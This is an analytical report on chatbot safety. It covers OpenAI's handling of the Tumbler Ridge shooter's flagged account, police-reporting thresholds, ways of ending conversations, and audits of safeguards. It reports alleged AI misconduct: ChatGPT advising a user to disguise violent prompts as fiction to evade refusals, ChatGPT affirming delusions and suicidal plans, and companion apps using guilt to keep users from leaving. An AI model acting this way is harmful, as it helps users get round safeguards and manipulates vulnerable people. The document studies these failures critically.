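On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the town's secondary school before killing herself. Six of the eight victims were children (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations*). Reports of nine deaths include the shooter. OpenAI gave the RCMP information about her after the attack. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for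 not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The public still knows only part of what the reviewers read in June. Mother Jones published a vivid account of the chats in September, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) cautioned that the magazine did not disclose its sources. On December 3, a federal judge in California refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed, and the plaintiffs have since filed complaints that describe them. The two sides are still arguing over the complete logs.

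OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, reports that by OpenAI's count ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of her prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These totals do not separate the two accounts, so they do not show what reviewers could see in June. They also partly support the plaintiffs, because hundreds of refusals to one user are a warning sign.

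### Target, means and time

OpenAI said its test for calling the police was whether a case involved an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. A risk is credible if the user seems to intend the harm and could carry it out, and imminent if the harm could happen soon.

O'Leary's letter suggests how reviewers applied this test. She wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. Under the older criteria, reviewers presumably gave those three details a lot of weight. The public evidence on each is uneven:

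| Detail | The chats | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Target | OpenAI says more than 10,000 messages mention neither the school nor any plaintiff; the plaintiffs say investigators saw a threat to "real people" | US prosecutors describe her discussing the school as a target in January 2026 |
| Means | The scenarios involved guns; public accounts of the June review do not establish whether she described guns she could get | Police had seized guns from her home and later returned them |
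| Time | OpenAI found no imminent planning | The attack came eight months after the ban |

The figure of 10,000 messages comes from OpenAI's motion to dismiss the lawsuits, which EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) summarises. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a user can plan a school shooting without naming the school. The article also reports an allegation that her last exchange with ChatGPT, on the day of the attack, was in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

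The clearest thing missing in June was a date, and she may not have had one yet. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged a man in Washington State with conspiring in the attack. They say the two exchanged messages about preparing it from November 2025, and that in January she asked whether he would report her if she chose her old school instead of a mall. If that is right, a rule that required a target and a date would not have led to a police report in June, even if OpenAI's reviewers had correctly understood everything she wrote.

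Imminence is a better test for suicide than for planned attacks. A suicidal crisis may pass within hours, so a crisis counsellor needs to know whether the person is in danger tonight. People often prepare mass shootings over months. By the time an attack is imminent, the police may have no time to investigate, and the person planning it may have stopped telling the chatbot anything.

Canadian law defines "imminent" more broadly. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that public safety can override lawyer-client confidentiality. The court considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the harm would be death or serious injury, and whether the danger was imminent. It said a threat is imminent if it creates a sense of urgency, even about some time in the future. Under that definition, a detailed plan for violence next year could be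 imminent.

### Why the ban did not remove the danger

Banning a user works well when the harm depends on the chatbot, as with spam, but a person planning a shooting can carry on without it. The ban may have denied Van Rootselaar some help for a while, but it did not affect her intentions or her access to guns.

The ban also meant that OpenAI's reviewers could no longer see whether her messages became more specific unless the company linked a new account to the old one, which it failed to do. Banned users also learn that someone has noticed them, so they may choose their words more carefully next time. The complaint covered by EconoTimes alleges that ChatGPT advised her, on another account, to present violent prompts as fiction.

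Even a perfectly enforced ban can lead someone to use another company's chatbot. OpenAI says that after a series of more cautious replies from ChatGPT, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the recent updates and would use another AI model. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A second company would not have known about the June flag.

Leaving the account open under close watch would have let OpenAI keep collecting evidence, but it would also have meant serving someone the company thought might be dangerous. It would be better to decide separately whether to ban a user and whether to call the police. If reviewers ban a user for violence but decide not to call the police, they could set a date to look at the case again and search for new accounts by that user in the meantime.

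Because she was 17, contacting her family was another option. The alerts that now notify a parent with a linked account of such a ban did not exist in June 2025.

### What a call might have done

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's claim that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". That is possible, but far from certain, because the police already knew about the shooter and had attended several mental health calls, the last in spring 2025. OpenAI has argued that the cases belong in a Canadian court partly because they involve local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation.

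However, the police and OpenAI each had information the other lacked. Officers knew about her mental health history and the guns, while OpenAI's reviewers knew that she was describing gun violence to a chatbot. Either set of facts might look less alarming on its own.

A relative has said that the police returned the guns about a month before the shooting, so a report in June could have given officers a reason to keep them. It is disputed whether keeping them would have changed the outcome. The RCMP said in February that it had never seized the main gun used at the school, but a later court filing alleges that it returned a gun the shooter used.

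### What OpenAI changed

In her letter of February 26, O'Leary committed OpenAI to setting up direct contacts with Canadian police, improving its detection of banned users who return, directing people to local helplines and periodically reassessing the thresholds its software uses for violence. The looser referral criteria were already in place, and she wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases.

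According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 28, 2026), after software flags an account or conversation, trained staff read it along with the surrounding chats and any pattern over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on or ban the user. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

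The threshold is still "imminent and credible", but reviewers can now decide that a risk meets it even if the user has not stated a target, means or time. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much evidence reviewers now require.

O'Leary also claimed that under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police if it discovered the account today. This is plausible, especially if investigators did recommend a referral under the earlier, stricter rules. But the claim is easy to make now that the user is known to have killed eight people. A fairer test would mix the June chats, without names, into a batch of similar cases and ask reviewers who had not heard of the shooting which ones they would report.

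O'Leary wrote that the work with experts had begun "several months ago", which was probably before the shooting. OpenAI did not answer when asked for the exact date, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the new criteria were in place before the shooting, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a report in time. The letter doesn't mention such a review. Any company that loosens its criteria should review its most serious recent bans, because the old threshold is most likely to have mattered in those cases.

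### More than 200 referrals

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 15 a week, for a service that had more than 800 million weekly users a year earlier. Crisis Text Line, a far smaller service, reported about 28 active rescues a day. The two figures cover different dangers, but the comparison suggests that OpenAI still refers to the police only a tiny fraction of the people its software flags.

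The company did not say how many reports concerned planned attacks on strangers, threats against a partner or something else, which countries the reports went to, or how often the police found a real danger. There is no comparable figure for earlier quarters, so it is impossible to tell how much the new criteria increased reporting. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027.

OpenAI is much more precise about some other contacts with the authorities. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of child exploitation sent to a national clearing house in the US in the first half of 2026. It also lists 28 emergency requests for user data from governments, but gives no count of the threats that OpenAI reported on its own initiative.

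A useful breakdown of reports to the police would cover the type of threat, the country, the time from flag to report, and what the police did. Information about the police response would be hard to collect, because police forces do not have to tell a company what they found. OpenAI could still publish how many cases it investigated in more depth and how many of those it decided not to report.

### Anthropic and Google

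Other companies' published rules are broader and vaguer. Anthropic's privacy policy lets it disclose personal data if it decides this is necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Google's policy on government requests for user information lets it give information to an agency if it reasonably believes this can prevent death or serious physical harm. The policy's examples include bomb threats, school shootings and suicide prevention.

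Both rules allow the company to make a report but don't require one. Neither explicitly requires the danger to be imminent, so either company could have reported a case like Van Rootselaar's under its rule. Whether it did so would depend on whether staff read the chats and on their internal instructions. OpenAI has published more about its procedure than these two policies contain, partly because it has had to defend that procedure.

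### The therapist's duty to protect

Psychotherapists have faced a similar problem for half a century. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

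Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist has a duty to protect a patient's intended victim. The duty arises when the therapist determines that the patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession. The therapist must then use reasonable care, which may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

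OpenAI denies that it has such a duty. In its December motion, it argued that it is unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI makes a similar argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned. The California court has scheduled a hearing on the Tumbler Ridge motion for February 2027.

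Several differences cast doubt on the comparison with therapy. A therapist knows the patient's name and history, can ask follow-up questions face to face, and has options short of calling the police, such as more frequent sessions or admission to hospital. Courts can also judge therapists against professional standards. OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger who may be joking or writing a novel, and no profession has yet defined what a competent reviewer would do.

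The comparison with therapists is stronger in other respects. Like a therapist, the company may be the only one that knows about a threat, because the user confided in its product. The *Tarasoff* court also considered the objection that nobody can predict violence reliably. It replied that therapists only had to use reasonable care, and that the therapist in that case had predicted the danger. If OpenAI's investigators did judge Van Rootselaar to be a credible threat, the difficulty of predicting violence is a poor excuse for ignoring their judgment.

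Even a full duty like California's might not have covered her. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood and did so after his release. California law now generally makes therapists liable only when a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Courts in some other states, such as Washington, have extended the duty to foreseeable victims whom nobody has named. People who want chatbot companies to report possible mass shootings are therefore asking for more than California requires of therapists.

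The most useful lesson from *Tarasoff* may be the standard of reasonable care, which concerns how a company reached its decision. A company can meet that standard and still be wrong about a particular user. A court or regulator could ask whether qualified people reviewed the user's case, whether they had clear criteria, who could overrule them and whether anyone wrote down the reasons.

### The case for reporting more

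The main argument for a lower reporting threshold is that the police can check things a company cannot, such as whether the user owns a gun, has a record of violence or is already under investigation. Reviewers who wait until the chat alone proves the danger is real leave out most of the available evidence. The possible harm is also much greater than in most of the company's other decisions.

A second argument is that companies have mixed motives. A mistaken report may bring bad publicity, while silence usually has no consequences for the company because most flagged users never attack anyone. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the only people looking at these safety systems are those who profit from them. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a national minimum threshold for reporting so that companies do not set their own.

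However, almost all the extra reports would concern people who were not going to hurt anyone, because serious plans are so rare. Suppose that 20% of the 200 quarterly referrals concern a real danger, or 40 cases, and that a lower threshold would raise the number to 2,000 referrals, 5% of them real, or 100 cases. The change would find 60 more dangerous people but add 1,740 reports about harmless ones, or 29 for each real case. It would be worth making only if a needless report did less than 1/29 of the harm that a justified one prevented. These numbers are invented, but a company should judge a lower threshold by the reports it would add, because the share of real cases would be lower among those than among all reports.

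Many of the harmless people would be writing fiction, and others would be venting about a boss or a former partner. Some would have obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can cause unwanted thoughts of stabbing or strangling a loved one. These thoughts horrify the person who has them and are not a sign of planned violence. A reviewer who reads only the frightening sentence could easily misjudge it. But reviewers also can't ignore everything that looks like a story, because ChatGPT allegedly suggested fiction as a disguise.

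Someone with access to another person's account could also trigger a report maliciously, by typing threats in the hope that armed officers would go to the owner's home. Hoax callers already try to get armed officers sent to people's homes, a practice known as "swatting".

The effects of reporting would differ by country. OpenAI operates in places where the police are violent or corrupt, and where a search of someone's chats might reveal that they are gay or oppose the government. It would have to decide which police forces to trust, and a single worldwide threshold for reporting would be hard to defend.

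More reporting also means more surveillance, because staff would read more private chats. More harmless people could end up in police files. Some people who have violent thoughts and want to be talked out of them would stop confiding in the chatbot, just as some suicidal users might if they feared it would alert their family.

The harm from a needless report depends mostly on how police respond. The harm is small if an officer checks a database, finds nothing and closes the file, but someone could die if armed police enter a home at night. The fairest compromise is to lower the threshold for asking specialists to check a case but keep a high one for sending officers to someone's home. A clearing house, like the one that receives reports of child exploitation, could review a chat alongside police records and pass on only the cases that still looked serious.

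For that to work, the company would have to state how certain it is, include enough of the conversation to show the context, and say whether the user might have been writing fiction. The police would have to treat the report as a reason to look further instead of as evidence of a crime. OpenAI has promised direct contacts with Canadian police, which could make it easier to discuss a report, but the company cannot control what officers do with it.

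The argument for reporting Van Rootselaar to the police seems strong even without hindsight. If the plaintiffs are right about the investigators' recommendation, trained people had read the chats in context and judged the threat credible. The police were well placed to check it. A report would have intruded somewhat on her privacy, but she had already lost her account over the same messages. The argument is weaker if the reviewers saw only violent stories with no link to real people. The full logs may eventually show whether that was so.

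### Why suicide is treated differently

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It set that privacy aside only for people who threatened others. The distinction has some logic, because a person planning an attack endangers people who have no say in the matter, while a suicidal user would bear the consequences of an unwanted police visit themselves.

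Those consequences can be fatal. In February 2026, a man in Hartford, Connecticut, called the police to say he was in a mental health crisis and was going to harm himself. Several officers talked to him and asked him to calm down. Another officer shot him within 30 seconds of arriving, as the man kept approaching with a knife. He died a few days later, and the mayor fired the officer.

The number of cases is another obstacle. If OpenAI reported even 1% of the roughly 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, it would send the police about 12,000 cases a week, about 800 times its recent rate of referrals. Its reviewers also do not talk to the person first and look for an alternative to involving the police, as crisis counsellors do.

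OpenAI still appears not to report adults to the police over self-harm. In the rules it published in April 2026, the company mentions notifying the police only about harm to others. For self-harm, ChatGPT directs the user to help, and OpenAI sends its alerts to family or friends instead of the police. The company has considered an exception for teenagers whose parents it cannot reach.

A blanket rule against calling the police about suicide is probably right for now, because OpenAI knows little about most users and some police visits go badly. OpenAI could reasonably make an exception when a user says that an attempt is under way, cannot or will not call for help, and has given an address. The first choice then should be an ambulance, or a mental health crisis team where one exists.

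The risk of suicide and the danger to others also overlap more than the rules imply. Some people who kill others intend to die in the attack, and Van Rootselaar's contacts with the police had included concerns about self-harm. If a reviewer treats such a person only as a suicide risk, the police may never hear about the threat to anyone else. When a user writes that he wants to kill himself and his family, OpenAI should therefore assess both risks and base its decision on whether to call the police on the threat to his family.

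## Ending, pausing or withdrawing from a conversation

When OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025, it cut off her conversations on that account without telling anyone who could check on her. A ban is the most drastic way to stop a dangerous conversation. Companies also have milder options, which leave the user able to do more:

| What the chatbot or company does | What sets it off | What the user can do next |
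|---|---|---|
| Refuses one request | A question whose answer could help someone do harm | Reword it or ask about something else |
| Drops a role play or topic | A story or subject that the model, a filter or a setting treats as harmful | Continue the same chat on other subjects |
| Suggests a break | Usually the length of the session | Take the break, or dismiss the message and keep typing |
| Ends the chat | In Claude, persistent abuse; in ChatGPT, signs of a fixation on violence | Start a new chat |
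| Suspends the account | In ChatGPT, several chats ended over violence, or other violations | Appeal, or wait for the suspension to end |

Withdrawal is missing from the table because nobody decides on it.

### Refusals, dropped stories and breaks

Under rules that OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026, ChatGPT will not reconstruct a past mass attack, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Users can still ask how an attack affected a community or how to spot warning signs, as Constantin notes. Because a refusal affects only one request, a user can reword a question until it gets through. OpenAI partly addresses this by also considering recent chats. If they contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more careful with any information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

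Dropping a role play goes further than refusing one request within it, which matters when the story itself is the problem. Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges that Gemini kept up a story of love and war with him for weeks. Refusing one request would have left the rest of that story intact. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes a setting that makes the chatbot more cautious about sexual, romantic or violent role play, but the setting helps only if it is already on when the story turns dangerous. The model also has to stay out of the story after dropping it. In the MIRROR-Eval test, a filter interrupted a Character.AI character, but one turn later the character was narrating a man's suicide plan again.

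Break reminders usually depend on how long a conversation has lasted rather than on its content. In August 2025, OpenAI added a pop-up to long ChatGPT sessions that asks whether this is a good time to stop. The user can dismiss it with a click.

There is little direct evidence on whether these reminders protect chatbot users, and the closest comparison may be gambling. In a 2015 study of 1.6 million sessions on an online slot machine, Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths compared two pop-ups that appeared after 1,000 games in a row. Only 0.67% of players stopped after a plain message, and 1.39% stopped after one that also said that few people play for so long and that playing longer doesn't improve the odds. People confiding in a chatbot have different reasons from gamblers to continue, so the percentages may not transfer, but a pop-up that is easy to dismiss probably won't stop most of the people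 who most need to stop.

Taking the break could help a user who hasn't slept, but they may return to the same problem because the whole earlier conversation is still there. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when the researchers gave it more of the earlier conversation. It would be better for the reminder to offer a new chat, provided that the chatbot carries over anything the user has said about being in danger.

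### Companion apps that ask the user to stay

Some companion apps do the opposite of suggesting a break. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user on six apps. After four exchanges it sent a farewell, such as a message that it was time to head out, and the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app:

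| App | Replies containing an emotional appeal to stay |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. The most common appeal made the user feel that they were leaving too soon. In others, the chatbot implied that it would suffer without the user, hinted at something they would miss, or described a character physically holding them back.

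The researchers then tested whether such appeals work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a plain farewell or one of five appeals, assigned at random. People who got the plain farewell stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. People stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing. The other appeals kept them for 42 to 63 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. About three-quarters of the participants who replied to an appeal said again that they wanted to leave.

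An extra minute or so is a small effect. The participants were paid volunteers who had only just started using the chatbot, and the experiment didn't measure harm to people who were already attached to one or in distress. It also doesn't show that companies wrote the appeals on purpose, since a model playing a devoted partner might produce them without being told to. But Flourish, a wellness app, produced none, so companies can avoid them. When someone is struggling to log off at three in the morning, an app that responds to a goodbye with guilt can make it harder for them to stop and sleep.

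A rule against prolonging conversations needs an exception for when a user's goodbye may mean they are about to attempt suicide. "Take care, have a peaceful day" is a good reply to someone going to bed, but a terrible one in that situation. The chatbot should ask whether the user is safe, without claiming to be lonely to keep them talking.

### How Claude and ChatGPT can end a chat

Anthropic designed its chat-ending option mainly to protect the model. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presents it as an easy precaution in case AI systems have welfare that matters morally, which the company considers highly uncertain. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it had the option.

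Claude may end a chat only when the user asks it to or, as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect an abusive or harmful conversation have failed. Anthropic tells it not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Once Claude ends a chat, the user cannot add new messages to it but can start another immediately. They can also edit an earlier message and continue from there, so that they don't lose a long conversation.

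The exception is sensible, but it works only if Claude detects the risk. Someone in crisis may seem abusive because they swear at the chatbot, mock its suggestions and reject every attempt to help. In DistressBench, agitated users received blank replies, probably because of a filter rather than this option, but the replies illustrate how easily a safeguard can misclassify distress as hostility.

Under OpenAI's October 30 plan to prevent violence by users, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when the conversation shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or seriously harming another person. If this happens in several conversations, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that the plan covers users of all ages. OpenAI developed it with experts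 in mental health and violence prevention, but has not defined the warning signs.

These different purposes could lead the two chatbots to treat the same person in opposite ways. If a user may be about to attack someone, Anthropic wants Claude to keep the chat open, whereas OpenAI's system might close it. The two rules don't cover exactly the same users, because a person can fixate on violence for months without being an imminent danger. OpenAI has a separate procedure for reporting imminent and credible threats to the police. But its published description of the plan includes no exception like Anthropic's. Such an exception would be useful for a user asking for help controlling violent thoughts.

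ChatGPT has probably started ending these chats, but this is unconfirmed. OpenAI said in October that the new safeguards would begin rolling out "in the next few weeks" but gave no date for any of them. An OpenAI help page on warnings and suspensions now links to an article for users whose conversation ended or whose account was suspended because of concerns about violence. This suggests the feature is live, though OpenAI may have prepared the article in advance. The company has not published how many chats have ended this way.

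A suspended user can appeal through a link in the notification email. OpenAI says that discussing a sensitive topic does not by itself lead to permanent closure. But parents with linked accounts may not hear about a pause. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) describes the alerts that OpenAI introduced in July to tell parents when it removes a teenager over violence. In October, OpenAI was still working on equivalent alerts for pauses. A pause is an earlier warning than a ban, so telling parents at that point is arguably more useful.

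Requiring several endings before a pause will protect most users from random mistakes, but it helps less for people who often write about violence for harmless reasons. In an invented example, two endings in a month lead to a pause, and each user has 40 chats a month. If each chat has a 0.1% chance of being ended by mistake, only about one user in 1,300 will have at least two endings. For a crime novelist whose chats each have a 5% chance, the probability is 60%. Any detector that wrongly flags a particular kind of writing will do so repeatedly, so OpenAI should have a person read the chats before it pauses an account.

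### A chatbot that stopped inviting people to talk

A chatbot can also discourage a user from saying more without ending the conversation. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would become less welcoming as a user disclosed more. They chose OLMo-2-32b, from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data and code are public, so other researchers can investigate the causes of its behaviour.

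The team took seven risk factors from a review of 50 years of suicide research: a past suicide attempt, past suicidal thoughts, past self-injury without suicidal intent, a stay in a psychiatric hospital, hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression and stressful events. They wrote a statement for each factor and ordered the statements differently for each of five fictional clients. In July 2025, 43 American volunteers (40 mental health professionals and three trainees) played the clients. The volunteers reworded each statement and sent it to the model. Before sending the next one, they marked whether the reply named the risk, expressed empathy, encouraged the user to reach out, gave a specific resource and invited more discussion.

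The volunteers marked 829 replies. Nearly all were empathetic and encouraged the user to seek support, but only 41% gave a specific resource, such as a named crisis line, and only 14% invited the user to keep talking about the problem. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the seventh message disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the same disclosure came in the first message. The odds that the model named the risk, however, rose by 62% with roughly every two messages.

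Judd and colleagues describe this as potentially stigmatising, because a user who has just disclosed something painful may feel dismissed. The design can't show that disclosure caused the decline, because each new message added exactly one risk factor, so the conversation grew longer at the same rate as the disclosures accumulated. A comparison with seven messages about something like moving house would show whether the model withdraws from suicide risk or just asks fewer questions in longer chats, though the effect might feel much the same to the user either way.

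The other main limit is that the study tested only one open model, released in spring 2025, without the banners and filters of a finished product. It used only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. Only the person who wrote each message rated the reply to it, though in an earlier study clinicians using the same criteria agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.73. The exact percentages may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, but the study identifies something that other tests could easily measure and that a benchmark would miss if it gave full marks for empathy and a helpline number.

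Inviting the user to keep talking also carries a risk, because the chatbot can become their only confidant, as ChatGPT allegedly did for Zane Shamblin. A better reply would continue the conversation and also encourage contact with someone else, for example by asking the student what has made tonight harder and whether her sister is awake.

### When stopping protects and when it abandons

Stopping is most likely to protect someone when the chat is making the danger worse, and most likely to leave them on their own when the danger comes from elsewhere and the chat is keeping them in contact. In many real conversations, the danger comes from elsewhere, and the chat both makes it worse and keeps the person in contact.

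Delusions are the strongest case for stopping a conversation. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. He found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. His analysis does not show that anything was flagged during the chats, but it suggests that detection was possible. Each reply gave Brooks more material for the delusion, so even a crude limit on the conversation might have slowed its growth.

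How the chatbot stops still matters, because someone with the beliefs that Gavalas allegedly held might take a sudden lockout as proof of them. According to The New York Times' profile of Brooks, he stopped believing in his discoveries when he described them to Google's Gemini, which told him they were very unlikely to be true. Gemini had no earlier conversation with him to stay consistent with. This suggests a better intervention for delusions than closing the chat. The chatbot could drop the story, say plainly that its earlier claims were false, suggest sleep, and encourage the user to show the conversation to somebody they trust. If it slips back into the story, the system should end that chat and let the user start a new one that doesn't carry the story over.

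The case for stopping is also strong when a user is rehearsing violence. Helping them imagine an attack in detail may make it feel more normal or achievable, and there is little reason to continue. But ending the chat, like banning Van Rootselaar, only stops the chatbot from contributing, so OpenAI still needs to decide whether to involve anyone else.

Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder may seem to fixate on violence because they keep asking whether their unwanted thoughts make them dangerous. Repeated reassurance can hurt them, so it is reasonable for a chatbot to limit it. But ending the chat with a notice about violence could seem to confirm that they are dangerous. The chatbot should instead explain why it will stop giving reassurance and suggest a clinician who treats the condition.

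Compulsive chatbot use does much of its harm by taking time away from sleep, work and other people. A time limit therefore makes more sense here than in almost any other case, especially if the user chose it when feeling better. For example, someone could ask an app to close at midnight and to make that hard to undo before morning. The company would still need an exception for a crisis, since a lonely user may have nobody else to talk to at that hour.

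The case against ending a conversation is strongest when the user is in acute suicidal danger. The student with a plan for Thursday would probably not be safer if the chatbot ended the chat. Shamblin's last conversation is a difficult counterexample, because his family alleges that hours of affirmation from ChatGPT encouraged him to die. Ending that conversation might have been safer than continuing it unchanged. But a company can also make the chatbot stop the affirmation, refuse to discuss the plan and keep trying to bring in another person, all without ending the chat.

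### What a safe ending would require

When a chatbot should leave a conversation with someone at risk is, according to Judd and colleagues, an important topic for future study. Anthropic's rules, OpenAI's appeals process and the practice of crisis counsellors each suggest part of an answer, and together they point to these conditions:

1. The chatbot has asked directly whether the user might hurt themselves or someone else.
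2. It has already tried milder steps, such as changing the subject or dropping a role play.
3. If the user is in danger, a handoff is complete, which means that a helper is with them or has answered.
4. The user knows why the chat is ending, how long any limit will last and how to appeal.
5. The user has a way back, and can still reach crisis help during a suspension.
6. Someone checks on the user afterwards if the danger was serious.

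The third condition is the hardest to meet, because general assistants do not yet offer warm handoffs to a helpline. Some users will also refuse every form of help. In those cases the best compromise is probably a restricted chat, in which the chatbot stops continuing the story or discussing the plan but still talks about staying safe and contacting someone. This would need thorough testing, because the restriction fails if the model drifts back into the old conversation.

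A restricted mode would also fix a weakness in account suspensions. A user whose account OpenAI has paused over violence may also be suicidal, and the pause could cut off the chatbot that has been offering them crisis resources. ChatGPT also cannot send a Trusted Contact alert if the user can no longer type the messages that would trigger it. OpenAI could keep one screen available during a suspension, with local helplines and a way to write to a trained person.

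The sixth condition is easy to meet for users who want it. Before a chat with the student ends, the chatbot could ask whether it may send her a short message the next day. The message does no harm if her sister has come over by then. If the student is alone again and Thursday is closer, it gives her an easy way to resume a conversation she might be too ashamed to reopen herself.

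## Checking whether the safeguards work in real use

If the student never answers the follow-up message, the company cannot tell whether its safeguards helped her. She may be with her sister, in hospital or just tired of the chatbot. To find out how well safeguards work for real people, a company would need five measurements:

| Measurement | How to calculate it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | Real cases that set off no protective step ÷ all real cases | Nobody has counted all the real cases |
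| False alarms | Harmless conversations flagged ÷ all conversations flagged | People have to read a sample of the flags |
| Time from disclosure to action | Minutes or messages between the first clear sign and the protective step | Reviewers have to agree which sign was the first clear one |
| Completed handoffs | Users who reached a helper ÷ users who were offered one | The helpline has the data, not the company |
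| What happened to the person | Share who were safe days or months later | The company usually does not know |

False alarms are the easiest to measure, because the company already has the flagged conversations and can ask people to read a few hundred of them.

Missed cases are much harder to find because they are among the conversations that nothing flagged. The detector in the earlier example misses 60,000 ChatGPT users a week, or about one in every 13,000 people it does not flag. Someone who read unflagged users' chats at random, spending five minutes on each user, would need about 1,100 hours to find one missed case. It takes less time to read many chats that scored just below the threshold and fewer from everywhere else, then weight the results by the size of each group. The company can't skip the low scores altogether, because its software allegedly gave Adam Raine's last photograph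 a score of zero.

A company can underestimate a delay if it starts timing too late. If it starts when its software first flags the student's plan, it may record a delay of a few seconds, even though she had said more than an hour earlier that she would be happy not to wake up.

Outcomes are hard to measure because someone who stops writing may have recovered, changed chatbots or died, and all three look the same in the company's data.

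### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt to count missed cases in real use. It audited Ash, the mental health app that gave a reporter in London the US crisis line. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and the other two are at Northwestern University and New York University.

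Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot itself should offer crisis resources when a user seems at risk of suicide or self-injury. Separately, a fast classifier looks for possible danger in the user's messages, and a slower language model checks any messages it flags. If the second check confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources.

The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A language model acting as a judge checked every conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. If the judge flagged a conversation that the app's classifier had not, two psychologists read it. A third psychologist settled any disagreement.

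| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags needed to count | 1 of 4 readings | 3 of 4 readings |
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Of these, already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed risk, but no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The psychologists found no conversation with a suicide risk in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources. The three failures all concerned self-injury. In one, the user's last message was only "SH", which probably meant self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to contact someone but gave no helpline number. In the third, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-injure without mentioning a helpline, and the user later wrote that the urge had gone away. This counted as a failure in the audit, although it may have been one of the more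 helpful conversations.

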